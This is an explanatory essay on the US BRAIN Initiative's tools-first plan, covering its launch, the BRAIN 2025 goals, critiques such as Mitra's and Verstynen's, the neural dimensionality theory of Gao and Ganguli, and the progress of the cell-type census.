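# The US BRAIN Initiative: its tools-first plan and what it delivered

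## How the BRAIN Initiative began and what it set out to do

The BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) is a public research programme in the United States. President Barack Obama launched it on 2 April 2013, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) took the lead. Its planners chose to put tools first. They wanted most of the early money to go into tools for recording, mapping and manipulating the brain, and expected researchers to use them later to settle questions and theories. People who fund interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside trained AI models, cite the programme because it was a large and well-documented bet that better tools would lead to an understanding of a network nobody could yet explain.

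### How neurons signal, and how researchers watch them

The human brain contains about 90 billion neurons, according to *The Brain Activity Map Project*, a web page from the Kavli Foundation, a charity that sponsored the programme's early planning. Each neuron holds a small voltage across its outer membrane. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, meaning the voltage jumps and falls back, often in less than a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down a long fibre to the neuron's contacts with other cells, called synapses. There it triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Slower chemicals such as serotonin act over seconds or minutes and alter the strength of synapses, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times.

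A neural circuit is a group of connected neurons that together carry out some function. In colour vision, for example, neural circuits combine signals from the eye's three kinds of colour detector to distinguish more than a million colours, and no single cell identifies the colour on its own. Yuste and Church (2014) argued that seeing a flower or recalling a scene from childhood may likewise show up only in the joint activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

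Researchers can measure this activity in several ways, but each misses something. An electrode, which is a fine wire or a silicon needle, picks up the voltage changes of nearby neurons directly and fast enough to time every spike. But it has to be inserted into the tissue, and in 2014 a recording usually covered tens to hundreds of cells. Even the best recordings were incomplete. Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015), in *The BRAIN Initiative*, gave the example of the retina, where electrodes had recorded from thousands of neurons, all of them output cells. The electrodes missed the many cells that process the image before it reaches the output cells, because those earlier cells do not spike.

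Calcium imaging uses a dye or protein whose glow changes in the presence of calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a camera can film the firing as flashes. The neurobiologist Rafael Yuste (2017) described an early success with the method in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*. In December 1988 Yuste, then a graduate student at Rockefeller University, soaked a slice of developing rat cortex in such a dye and found that every neuron had taken it up. The neurons blinked in films of these slices, but Yuste's supervisor, Larry Katz, blamed an old, flickering lamp. Yuste then added tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes, and the blinking stopped, which showed that it came from the neurons' spikes. The method captures many cells at once, but its timing is imprecise because the calcium signal rises and fades more slowly than a spike. By 2014 researchers had filmed up to 100,000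 neurons in the transparent larva of the zebrafish, though only at low speed. Most brains are harder to film because they are opaque and scatter the light.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can scan a whole living human brain without surgery. Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, but its resolution is low. In 2014, the smallest volume it could distinguish was a little over a cubic millimetre, which holds tens of thousands of neurons, and it produced one averaged signal for all of them.

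These three methods record activity, while a connectome maps the neurons and synapses in all or part of a brain, showing which cells could influence which. Only the electron microscope resolves every synapse. Researchers slice the tissue very thinly, photograph each slice, and trace each fibre from one image to the next. The tracing takes far longer than the photography. One rough estimate in NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), the report that became the programme's plan, was that a cubic millimetre of cortex would take 10,000 person-years and cost more than $100 million. The finished map shows the structure of dead tissue and records no activity.

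Cell typing sorts neurons into classes by the genes they express, their shape, their electrical behaviour and their connections. In 2014 neuroscientists had no agreed definition of a cell type, but they wanted the classes because a known genetic marker for a class lets experimenters make only those cells glow or respond to a stimulus.

The last group of methods changes neural activity. Electrical stimulation is fast and usable in patients, but the current also excites nerve fibres that only pass by the electrode. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers genetically modify chosen cells to carry a light-sensitive channel or pump, then switch those cells on or off with pulses of light. Because tissue scatters light, reaching deep structures usually requires an optical fibre. In chemogenetics, researchers put a designed receptor into the chosen cells and activate it with a drug, which spreads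 easily through the brain but can take hours or days to wear off.

An example from the NIH plan shows why researchers want these methods together. When an animal holds its gaze steady, certain neurons keep firing, apparently storing a memory of the eye's position. One explanation is that the neurons excite one another in a loop. Recording them shows that the firing persists, but several mechanisms could explain it equally well. A wiring diagram of the same neurons would show whether the loop exists, and switching some of them off would show whether the memory depends on it. In 2014, combining even two of these steps in the same animal was a feat. Neuroscientists could study single cells in detail or whole brains at low resolution, but they had little access to the scale in between, at which thousands or millions of neurons work together.

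### The Brain Activity Map and the launch

The proposal that led to the programme aimed at that middle ground. In September 2011 four research foundations brought 25 neuroscientists and nanoscientists to Chicheley Hall, an English country house. In the last session Yuste proposed developing the technology to record every spike from every neuron in a circuit. Several participants objected, but that evening Yuste and four others (Paul Alivisatos, George Church, Ralph Greenspan and Michael Roukes) circulated a draft of what they called the Brain Activity Map. They modelled its scale on the Human Genome Project. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) gave the idea in its simplest form, which was to record all the spikes in a circuit, infer the wiring from them, and eventually do this for every neuron in a brain at once.

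The group sent its paper to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Tom Kalil took it up. A year and a half of meetings followed, along with workshops that drew more than 100 experts. Alivisatos and colleagues made the public case in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2012. Their premise was that a circuit's function is emergent, meaning it arises from the coordinated activity of many neurons. If so, sampling a few cells at a time will miss it, however long the sampling goes on.

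Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013) restated the proposal in *The Brain Activity Map*, published in *Science* in March 2013, weeks before the launch. They described the project as "essentially a technology-building research program" with three goals: to record most or all of the neurons in a circuit, to influence each of them individually, and to understand what the circuit does. Their targets were to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year ten, and to observe a million by year fifteen, enough to cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or an area of a mouse's cortex.

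Obama announced the initiative in the State of the Union address of February 2013 and launched it at the White House that April. Three federal research agencies joined at the start: NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, took part in the planning, and so did private partners including the Allen Institute for Brain Science, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and the Kavli Foundation. NIH committed $40 million of new money for the first year, fiscal 2014, and awarded $46 million that year, according to Jorgenson and colleagues.

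Planning then passed to a new panel. Yuste recalled this as bittersweet and wrote that none of the originators had any further part in the planning, which ruled out a conflict of interest. That is true of the five from Chicheley Hall, but three co-authors of the *Science* article (Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski) sat on the new panel.

### What BRAIN 2025 asked for

Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford led the panel, a working group of 15 neuroscientists and engineers. Several members were toolmakers, including Roger Tsien, who had developed the calcium indicators that work like Yuste's depended on. NIH's director, Francis Collins, asked the group for goals, timetables and costs. It worked for 14 months, held four workshops in the summer of 2013, and issued an interim report that September, which NIH used to draw up its first calls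 for proposals. The final report, BRAIN 2025, came out on 5 June 2014.

The working group limited the initiative to neural circuits, leaving molecular neuroscience, psychology and research on particular diseases to NIH's existing budgets. Its plan for circuits was much broader than the Brain Activity Map's. It kept recording and manipulation, and added a census of cell types, wiring maps and a programme of human research. The table lists the seven goals, with one deliverable for each and some of the group's milestones.

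| Goal | A concrete deliverable | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovering diversity | A census of brain cell types, the "parts list" | Full census of two brain regions, preliminary census of at least four more | First-draft census of all major regions of the mouse brain; genetic access to at least 200 mouse cell types |
| 2. Maps at multiple scales | Faster, more accurate imaging and reconstruction of neural circuits | A 100- to 1,000-fold cut in the time needed to trace cells in electron-microscope images | Synapse-level maps of key areas in several individual animals |
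| 3. The brain in action | New electrodes, optical sensors and microscopes for large-scale recording | Instruments for recording 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in behaving mammals | Instruments for recording 1 to 10 million |
| 4. Demonstrating causality | Tools that switch chosen cells on and off | Control of hundreds to thousands of neurons during behaviour | Independent control of 100 cells in year 6, 1,000 in year 7, 10,000 in year 8 |
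| 5. Identifying fundamental principles | Methods for finding structure in very large data sets | Software to separate and decode the spikes of 100,000 to 1 million neurons | The same for still larger recordings, combined with wiring data |
| 6. Advancing human neuroscience | Teams of clinicians, scientists and engineers to study consenting patients with brain implants | Pilot trial networks | Routine capture of research data during brain surgery |
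| 7. From BRAIN Initiative to the brain | Experiments that combine recording, stimulation, cell types, wiring and theory | Recording a pattern of activity with light, then replaying it into the same circuit | Use of the combined methods on perception, emotion, memory and decisions |

Some of these targets were even more demanding than the Brain Activity Map's. That proposal allowed fifteen years to reach a million neurons, while the working group wanted instruments that could reach one to ten million by 2025. The group called its milestones very ambitious and did not expect researchers to meet all of them on time. It also expected later discoveries to make some of them pointless. A missed milestone alone is therefore weak evidence of failure.

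The plan covered ten years from fiscal 2016. The first five would focus mainly on building and validating technology, and the second five on combining the technologies and using them to answer questions about the brain. The working group recommended that NIH's spending rise to $400 million a year over fiscal 2016–20 and then continue at about $500 million a year over 2021–25, for a total of at most $4.5 billion. The group estimated that this was around 5% of what NIH spent on brain research, and it wanted the money to be in addition to funding for existing programmes. It had done no detailed costing and called its estimates extremely optimistic, since the budget left out the cost of regulatory approval, which could be $100 million to $200 million for a single new implant.

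The NIH group also set criteria for judging the programme. In the short term, the test was whether researchers everywhere could get the new tools and data, and the group considered a tool's use outside the laboratory that made it the best sign of its value. In the long term, the programme was to be judged only by the scientific and medical advances it led to.

### How far "tools before theories" is fair

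The plan's budget and timetable were tools-first. The working group devoted the first five years mainly to technology. It proposed modest early funding for experiments that combine methods to answer a question, rising substantially in years six to ten, and it expected the most serious scientific advances to come after the tools had been shown to work. It compared researchers using the new recording methods to Galileo turning the first telescope on the sky.

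The plan put tools first but did not make theory wait. Theory is the fifth of its seven goals and has milestones from the first year. The NIH group wanted theorists involved in every experiment from the design stage, partly to work out how many neurons to record and for how long. It said its focus was "not on technology per se" but on tools for gaining insight into the nervous system, and it called the line between the plan's phases a matter of emphasis. It also proposed technology grants that would pair the people who build a tool with the people who will use it, arguing that only research driven by a question reveals a method's strengths and limits.

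Theory was part of the plan from the start, but it had little influence on what the programme would measure. The recording and stimulation goals specify numbers of neurons, while many of the theoretical milestones read more like ambitions for the whole field. One milestone for the first five years is a detailed understanding of the mechanisms behind different forms of learning. A funder couldn't tell from this which theory to test or which measurement would decide between two rival theories. The group declined to rank the big questions, and Yuste noted that it stayed agnostic on emergence, the one theoretical commitment behind the original proposal. The group justified its choice of circuits largely on the grounds that instruments were improving fastest there and that progress is limited mainly by which experiments are technically possible.

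The plan assumes that researchers who can see enough of a circuit can work out what it does. The working group included two direct tests of this assumption in the first five years. One was to record every neuron in the brain of a worm or fly larva during natural behaviour, then check whether the recordings explain the animal's full range of behaviour. The other was to film as many neurons as possible in a single zebrafish over several hours, then reconstruct the wiring of that fish's brain.

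## The case for building tools first, and the first objections

The plan's defenders based their case for building tools first partly on the history of science and partly on the state of neuroscience. Critics began objecting to the idea in 2013, before NIH had finished its plan, and some of their objections applied much more strongly to the original Brain Activity Map than to BRAIN 2025.

### Why instruments might have to come first

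The working group argued by analogy with Galileo, who turned a telescope on Jupiter in January 1610 and found four moons that no theory had predicted. The group expected similar surprises from the new recording methods. In NIH's plan, it predicted new forms of neural coding as exciting as the discovery of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

Jupiter's moons suit the analogy better than Venus does. Late in 1610 Galileo saw Venus pass through a full set of phases, like the Moon's. This mattered because astronomers already had rival models of the heavens. Ptolemy's model ruled those phases out, while the one Copernicus had published 67 years earlier allowed them. Place cells are an awkward example too, because John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found them in 1971 with electrodes that picked up only a few cells at a time, in rats free to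 move around.

The physicist Freeman Dyson made a more general case for tools. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had described revolutions as changes of concept, in which anomalies pile up until a crisis brings in a new framework. The historian Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* emphasised instruments instead. Dyson leaned towards Galison's view and held that revolutions owe at least as much to tools as to ideas, according to *Chemistry and Biology*, a Scientific American blog post on Dyson's thesis. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in 500 years and about twenty tool-driven ones. The biologist Sydney Brenner held a similar view, and scientists often repeat his remark that techniques come first, then discoveries, then ideas.

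The philosopher John Bickle applied the thesis to neuroscience. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (2016), he argued that new experimental tools set off revolutions in the field, without the anomalies and crises that Kuhn's account requires. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (2018) examines this claim and adds that some of biology's most famous advances also fit Kuhn's account badly. The discovery of DNA's structure, for instance, overthrew no earlier framework.

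Even if Dyson's tally is right, a funder can learn little from it about how often large tool-building programmes lead to new understanding. Dyson started from revolutions and looked back for their causes, which leaves out every instrument that worked but changed nothing. Dyson's view was also milder than the tally suggests. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Dyson called both Galison's picture and Kuhn's true but incomplete.

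In *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience* (2016), the philosopher Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, a member of the NIH working group, answered the complaint that neuroscience is rich in data and poor in theory. They agreed that theory was lacking, since nobody can yet fully explain how we see or swat a fly. But they thought the field was also poor in data about networks, the level that connects single neurons to whole brain systems. For 50 years researchers had mostly recorded one neuron at a time, which Churchland and Sejnowski compared to looking at a scene through a soda straw. With so little evidence about how networks operate, too many theories remain possible. Better theories therefore depend on better network data, which require new instruments.

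This is a fair description of the recordings, but theorists had done some good work without network data. One success Churchland and Sejnowski cite is the temporal-difference algorithm, which models how dopamine neurons learn to respond to a signal that predicts a reward. Theorists took the algorithm from machine learning and matched it to recordings of single neurons.

Data may also not be the main thing theorists lack. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagined that experimenters could measure every connection in a circuit, every neuron's activity and every change that comes with learning. People who study artificial neural networks already have this access and can run virtually any experiment they like, yet Gao and Ganguli wrote that the field still lacked a meaningful understanding of how those networks work. This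 suggests that complete access isn't enough for understanding, though it may be necessary. Other researchers later tested a similar question on a microprocessor.

### Mitra's case against recording every spike

In 2013, the neuroscientist Partha Mitra set out a detailed early objection in the *Scientific American* article "What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal." Mitra welcomed more money for brain research and did not object to better electrodes, but rejected the goal of recording every spike from every neuron as conceptually incoherent. Mitra had also begun a rival project to map the circuits of the mouse brain.

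One problem is that the record would never be complete, because spikes depend on what reaches the animal from outside as well as on its own network. To make sense of a full recording, researchers would also have to record every stimulus and everything the animal did, then repeat the work for other animals, because individuals differ and each has its own history. If researchers instead limited the number of neurons and controlled the stimuli, Mitra wrote, they would be doing what neuroscientists already do, with a specialised technology project added.

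"The Brain Activity Map", published in *Science*, had described the project as essentially a technology-building programme, so this objection applies more to the slogan than to the proposal. An experiment also doesn't have to test every condition. If neurons respond similarly to similar conditions, a limited set can stand in for the rest, an idea that Gao and Ganguli made precise. The NIH group also gave behaviour its own section in BRAIN 2025. It wanted automated video analysis of what animals do, and long experiments on single individuals, because no two animals have identical brains.

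Mitra next argued that recording a brain's activity does not reveal the laws that govern it. A tape recorder can play back every English sentence a person has spoken without knowing English. Linguists distinguish a speaker's performance, what the person happens to say, from competence, what the person is able to say. Mitra wanted the neural equivalent of competence, the laws that govern what a brain could do in any circumstances. Mitra thought that the wiring and physiology of single neurons set those laws, so someone who knew both could in principle derive every spike. Mitra considered it a form of mind-body dualism to claim that an "emergent level" of activity could not be derived this way even in principle. Mitra therefore proposed mapping the connections between neurons and measuring the cells themselves.

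The tape recorder argument is a good one, because a recording contains no laws until someone infers them. The charge of dualism is weaker. Alivisatos and colleagues started from the premise that a circuit's function arises from many neurons acting together. That premise is consistent with wiring and physiology determining the outcome, as long as the outcome can't be derived from them in practice. The derivation is certainly hard. The NIH group pointed out that even the finest anatomical map does not define a working circuit, because synapses vary in strength. Mitra's alternative also falls short of understanding. Gao and Ganguli argued that if simulating every ion channel were the only way to predict behaviour, we would hesitate to say that we understood it.

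Mitra's last argument came from physics. The Brain Activity Map had cited collective phenomena in matter as a parallel for the brain, and Mitra replied that this got the history backwards. Physicists worked out thermodynamics before they understood molecules in detail. They discovered magnetism and superconductivity at the large scale, built the theoretical framework there, and later refined it with microscopic measurements. Most microscopic detail makes no difference at the larger scale. Physicists can derive the equation for sound from the conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid, without tracking individual molecules.

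Mitra suggested that the large-scale facts about brains are behaviour, memory, attention and the electrical rhythms recorded by electrodes on the scalp, and that the deeper principles would come from what an animal has to do to survive. Mitra added that two decades of recording dozens to hundreds of neurons at once had not led to any tremendous new insight.

The history is accurate, and it is a strong argument against recording every neuron but a weaker one against recording many. Physicists can measure pressure and temperature with simple instruments. Neuroscientists can observe behaviour just as directly, but they don't know which variables inside the brain correspond to pressure and temperature, and scalp rhythms combine the activity of too many cells to reveal them. One reason to record from large samples of neurons is to look for such variables.

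By June 2014 the NIH group had given up the goal of recording every neuron, which Mitra had attacked. It wrote that in an ideal world a neuroscientist "might or might not want to know" what every neuron was doing, and called this a subject of debate. It asked instead for recordings of much higher fidelity over larger areas and longer times, and kept complete recordings only as test cases in a few small nervous systems.

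The group had in mind an old puzzle about the roles of single neurons and whole populations. In the 1980s, voltage-sensitive dyes showed more than 100 neurons becoming active when the sea slug *Aplysia* withdrew its gill, but other experiments suggested that just a few neurons controlled how the reflex changed with experience. The puzzle was still unsettled thirty years later.

BRAIN 2025 also included the wiring maps that Mitra had found missing from the original proposal. It retreated only partly from complete recording, as its summary of the recording goal still refers to "complete neural networks" in all areas of the brain. Outsiders were slow to notice the change, and in December 2014 Prospect's *Are we living in the age of the brain?* still described the initiative as an attempt to map the activity of every neuron.

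### Whether a theory has to come first

Tim Verstynen thought the comparison with the Human Genome Project showed what was wrong with the plan. In a passage that The Dish reproduced in *Neuroscience's Big Data Problem* in May 2013, Verstynen argued that biologists could use the genome sequence because they already understood how DNA codes for proteins, whereas neuroscientists have no such core theory, so a detailed map would make the brain no easier to understand. Verstynen wanted the government to fund better theories first.

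Verstynen is right that theory guided the genome project. Sequencers knew from it what to record and how to read the result. The objection is strongest against large-scale recording, where nobody could say in advance what a finished data set would contain, and weaker against the census of cell types. The NIH group chose the census partly because it has a natural first endpoint. Even without a theory of thought, researchers can check whether the types they have found account for all the cells.

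A core theory also helped genomics less than the comparison implies. Prospect noted that biologists with the whole sequence still had only a rudimentary knowledge of how genomes relate to traits. A theory-first programme faces the difficulty that Churchland and Sejnowski described, because theorists need data to choose between theories. One scientist on the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain on computers, called this a chicken-and-egg situation.

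The neurobiologist Florian Engert took a position in between. In *The Big Data Problem* (2014), he thought that the technology was worth paying for and that the volume of data was a distraction. He calculated that filming the whole brain of a mouse, with its 100 million neurons, 1,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds would produce about 500 petabytes of images. A list of when each neuron fired, at an average of five spikes a second, would take about 500 gigabytes. The complete wiring diagram would shrink from about 500 petabytes to a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

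Engert thought the hard part was deciding what to ask and what an answer would look like, ideally well before anyone collects data. Engert therefore treated wiring and activity differently. A contract laboratory could produce wiring diagrams on an industrial scale, since everyone knows what the finished product is. A recording of the whole brain is useful only as part of an experiment designed around a particular behaviour, so the product to deliver is a microscope that ordinary laboratories can use. By this reasoning the BRAIN Initiative had the right aim, but Engert doubted that its tools would fundamentally change how neuroscientists work.

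The psychologist Gary Marcus asked what a good theory of the brain would look like. In an op-ed that the Deccan Herald carried, he ruled out unified equations like those physicists hope for, because evolution works by accident. No general theory, he argued, would have predicted that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, has vastly more neurons than the prefrontal cortex. He wanted a bridge between the language of neurons and the language of psychology. The discovery of DNA had provided a similar bridge by showing how a physical structure could store and copy hereditary information. Marcus complained that neither the American nor the European project was spending enough on building one for the brain.

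DNA is a mixed precedent, since James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray images as well as an idea. Gao and Ganguli partly answered Marcus's question by proposing a test for a theory of the brain, though the test doesn't specify what the theory would contain. They borrowed it from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For the brain, this would mean a series of models at different levels of detail, each able to predict important features of behaviour. Moving between them would show which biological details matter.

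### How many neurons are enough

Gao and Ganguli also used mathematics to address one part of the dispute, which was what neuroscientists could learn before they were able to record whole circuits. In 2015 neuroscientists could record hundreds of neurons at once, in circuits that contained a million to a billion. That number was doubling about every 7.4 years, and at that rate they would not be able to record a whole circuit for more than a century.

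The activity of M recorded neurons at any moment can be represented as a point in a space of M dimensions, where each axis is one neuron's firing rate. During an experiment, the point traces a path. In practice, the neurons' firing rates rise and fall together, so the path stays close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the M it would explore if they varied independently.

Principal components analysis finds the patterns of joint activity and the variance that each explains, which we can call μ₁, μ₂ and so on. A measure called the participation ratio then gives the effective number of dimensions, D:

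D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

D is 10 if ten patterns share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one pattern accounts for nearly all of it. In many experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, a few patterns captured much of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

One explanation is that brains are simpler than they look, but Gao and Ganguli suspected that the tasks were simple. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) gave the full argument in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, which applies to experiments in which researchers repeat a task many times and average the results.

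Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, and the reach lasts a time T. The activity of a population of neurons cannot change arbitrarily fast. It takes a time τ before the pattern looks appreciably different, so the path can turn into new dimensions only about T/τ times. The same reasoning applies to the direction of the reach. A full circle of targets covers 2π radians, and the activity looks different only when the direction changes by some angle Δ. The path explores the most dimensions if time and direction contribute independently, in which case the two limits multiply. For a task with K such parameters, the limit is the neural task complexity, or NTC:

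NTC = C × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

Here L is the range of each parameter and λ is the distance over which activity stays similar. C is a constant, which for these reaching tasks is (2/π) raised to the power K/2. Gao and colleagues proved that

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

They then checked the bound against recordings from two monkeys that reached for eight targets arranged in a circle. The last column of the table gives their forecast for a harder experiment, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere.

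| | Monkey H | Monkey G | Reaches in three dimensions (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: T/τ | 600 ms / 126 ms = 4.76 | 600 ms / 146 ms = 4.11 | 4.41 |
| Direction: 2π/Δ | 6.28 / 1.82 = 3.45 | 6.28 / 1.91 = 3.29 | 3.37 for each of two angles |
| Constant C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Upper limit on dimensions (NTC) | 10.5 | 8.6 | 25.4 |
| Dimensions measured | 7.1 | 4.6 | – |
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 | at least 300 needed for 20% error |

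For monkey H, the activity of the 109 neurons had 7.1 dimensions out of a possible 10.5. Recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex could not have raised the figure above 10.5, provided that the other neurons behave like the ones in the sample. Since Gao and colleagues could not add neurons, they discarded two-thirds of monkey H's, and the number of dimensions in parts of the task hardly changed. When they shortened the stretch of movement, the number fell roughly in proportion.

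An experimenter can use the bound to decide what to do next. If D is close to the number of neurons and far below the NTC, recording more cells should help. If D is close to the NTC, only a richer task will reveal more. If D is far below both, the circuit must be restricting the activity, which would be a finding about the brain. Gao and colleagues placed both monkeys in the second case. That is fair for monkey H, but monkey G's activity reached only a little over half its limit.

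Knowing the number of dimensions does not give the shape of the path. For that, Gao and Ganguli treated a recording as a shadow. A few neurons show the full path from one angle, and the shadow is accurate if the activity is spread across many neurons. To keep distances along the path correct to within a fraction ε, the 2015 paper gave the number of neurons as

M ≥ (K/ε) × log(NTC)

The 2017 version is more demanding. It replaces ε with ε² and adds a term for the total number of neurons in the region, N:

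M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

The c's are fixed constants. N enters only as a logarithm, so a region with a billion neurons requires recording only slightly more neurons than one with a million. Halving the error, by contrast, quadruples the number of neurons that must be recorded, from 300 to about 1,200 in the three-dimensional task.

Those numbers are small compared with the plan's recording targets, which rose into the millions. For averaged activity in one region during a simple task, recording the extra cells would add almost nothing. The NIH group acknowledged that where activity has few dimensions, choosing neurons well matters far more than recording all of them. It also warned that a simple task or a short recording can make the number of dimensions look artificially low.

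The case for larger recordings is stronger when researchers can't average over repeated trials, since an animal in a complicated setting may rarely do the same thing twice. Gao and Ganguli solved a simplified version of this problem, in which the activity occupies d dimensions and researchers record M neurons over P single trials. M and P must each exceed d, and so must the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by √(MP). More neurons can therefore make up for fewer trials. With 20 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, M times P must exceed 40,000, which takes slightly more than 200 neurons and 200 trials, or 400 neurons and 100 trials.

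The theory also assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, so it applies to one well-mixed region at a time. If a few special cells carry the signal, a random sample will probably miss them. Averaging removes any activity that differs from one repetition to the next, and there may be a lot of it. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory recorded a million neurons at once in mice and found that the number of dimensions kept rising as it included more cells. Vaziri suggested in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been low because researchers had recorded too few neurons.

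Half of the variance in those mice's neural activity lay in just 16 dimensions related to behaviour. The rest had no immediate connection to anything the animals did. This is compatible with the bound, which covers only averaged activity during a task. The result partly supports both sides of the argument, because nobody could have seen the extra dimensions without the new microscope, but the recording alone does not show what they are for.

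The count also depends on what a researcher means by a dimension. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, gives the example of grid cells, which help rats keep track of where they are. Standard analysis of the activity of hundreds of these cells found about six dimensions. A method that allows for curvature found that the activity lay on the surface of a doughnut, which has only two. Theorists had predicted the doughnut, so here a large recording confirmed an existing idea.

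However, a low count may reveal little about how a circuit works. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) calculated the count that a randomly connected network would produce. Once they allowed for the length of a real experiment, the result matched recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. A monkey's reach lasts about a second and the neural activity takes about a tenth of a second to change, so each reach provides only about ten independent samples, too few to clearly distinguish random from organised wiring.

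Zhao and colleagues then worked out which measurements would separate them better. One is to record the same neurons in two situations and compare the directions in which their activity fluctuates, because these can differ greatly even when the average responses are similar. They also specified which results would point to organised wiring, so experimenters can know what to look for before they record.

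## The instruments and cell atlases, measured against the plan

BRAIN 2025 set numerical targets for cell types, recording and intervention, so results in those areas are fairly easy to check. A second working group checked them at the halfway point in NIH's *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (2019), usually known as BRAIN 2.0. It found the census of cell types ahead of schedule and the largest recording targets still out of reach. Since then, researchers have finished a first draft of the mouse census and filmed about a million neurons at once. However, other funders paid for some of the best-known tools.

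### The census of cell types

In 2014 identifying cell types was slow, and NIH's planners hoped to make it ten times faster within five years. They suggested starting with the retina and spinal cord, where researchers already knew many of the types.

Single-cell RNA sequencing made the work far faster. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes are active. In the most common version, researchers separate a piece of tissue into single cells and trap each one in a droplet with a bead. The bead carries DNA strands that attach to the cell's RNA. Each strand includes a barcode, a short sequence that differs from bead to bead. Researchers can then sequence the RNA from thousands of cells together and use the barcodes to sort the results by cell. Frozen human tissue does not separate into whole cells, so they usually sequence the RNA from the nuclei instead.

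The output is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each of about 20,000 genes. Software links each cell to the cells with the most similar gene activity, then groups them into clusters that have many links within them and few to other cells. Repeating the procedure inside each cluster gives a tree, with broad divisions such as neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells) near the trunk and thousands of narrow clusters at the tips. Researchers must decide when to stop splitting, for example by requiring that two clusters differ in some minimum number of genes, and a looser rule produces more clusters from the same cells.

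NIH started with ten pilot projects in 2014 and launched the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network in 2017. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018) put the network's planned budget at $250 million over five years, the largest of any project in the programme.

The network first tried its methods on the mouse motor cortex. Its atlas of that area, published in 2021, drew on more than 500,000 cells and included 56 types of neuron that appeared consistently across different sequencing methods. An atlas of the whole mouse brain followed in 2023. Ngai (2024), the programme's director, reported in *BRAIN @ 10* that the network had sequenced more than 32 million cells, distinguished more than 5,000 types and mapped their locations. A draft atlas of the human brain also came out in 2023. It grouped more than three million nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The nuclei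 came from only three donors, so the draft reveals little about how people differ.

The first draft of the mouse census arrived about two years ahead of the plan, partly because the target turned out to be easy. The planners set it before 2015, when a droplet technique appeared that made single-cell RNA sequencing cheap enough for millions of cells. NIH's 2019 reviewers wrote that the target predated single-cell RNA sequencing itself, which isn't quite right, because NIH's 2014 plan lists the method among several then under development.

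### Whether a cluster is a cell type

The census exceeded its numerical targets but missed a more basic goal of the 2014 plan, which was for researchers to agree within five years on what defines a cell type. In 2019 the reviewers were still asking what a type is and whether the concept is useful. They worried that gene activity might become the definition just because it is the easiest property to measure.

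In the retina, the cell types that researchers find by sequencing very closely match those they find by other methods, but the reviewers warned that the retina may be a special case. Elsewhere, neurons that send their fibres to different parts of the brain sometimes show no corresponding difference in gene activity. This matters to circuit research because a neuron's fibres determine which other cells it can influence.

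Members of the census network tested how well cell types defined by gene activity matched the cells' electrical behaviour and shape in the mouse motor cortex. They recorded the electrical behaviour of more than 1,300 neurons through fine glass pipettes, drew out each cell's contents for sequencing, and traced the shapes of many of the cells. The broad families of neurons differed clearly on all three measures, but neighbouring clusters within a family tended to blend into one another. The families therefore look like real divisions, while some of the clusters may be arbitrary cuts through a continuum.

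The list of cell types also depends on an animal's age. A 2025 atlas of the developing mouse visual cortex covers about 570,000 cells, from the embryo to adulthood. New types kept appearing after birth, many around the time the eyes open.

Even if every cluster were real, researchers would still have to find out how many matter. The visual cortex alone has more than 100 clusters at the finest level. But the 2019 reviewers pointed out that theorists have reproduced many aspects of brain function with artificial networks of identical units. They asked what explanatory power a model would gain from including precise cell types, and the atlases do not show this.

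### Reaching the cells on the list

The plan's other main target for cell types was genetic access to at least 200 of them in the mouse, meaning the ability to put a gene into one type and no other.

In 2014, researchers usually targeted a tool to chosen cells in mice by breeding two genetic changes into one animal. The first made those cells produce an enzyme called Cre. The second added the tool in a form that stayed off until Cre switched it on. Breeding these mice took time and money, the method did not transfer easily to other species, and neuroscientists regularly used only a small number of the Cre mouse lines.

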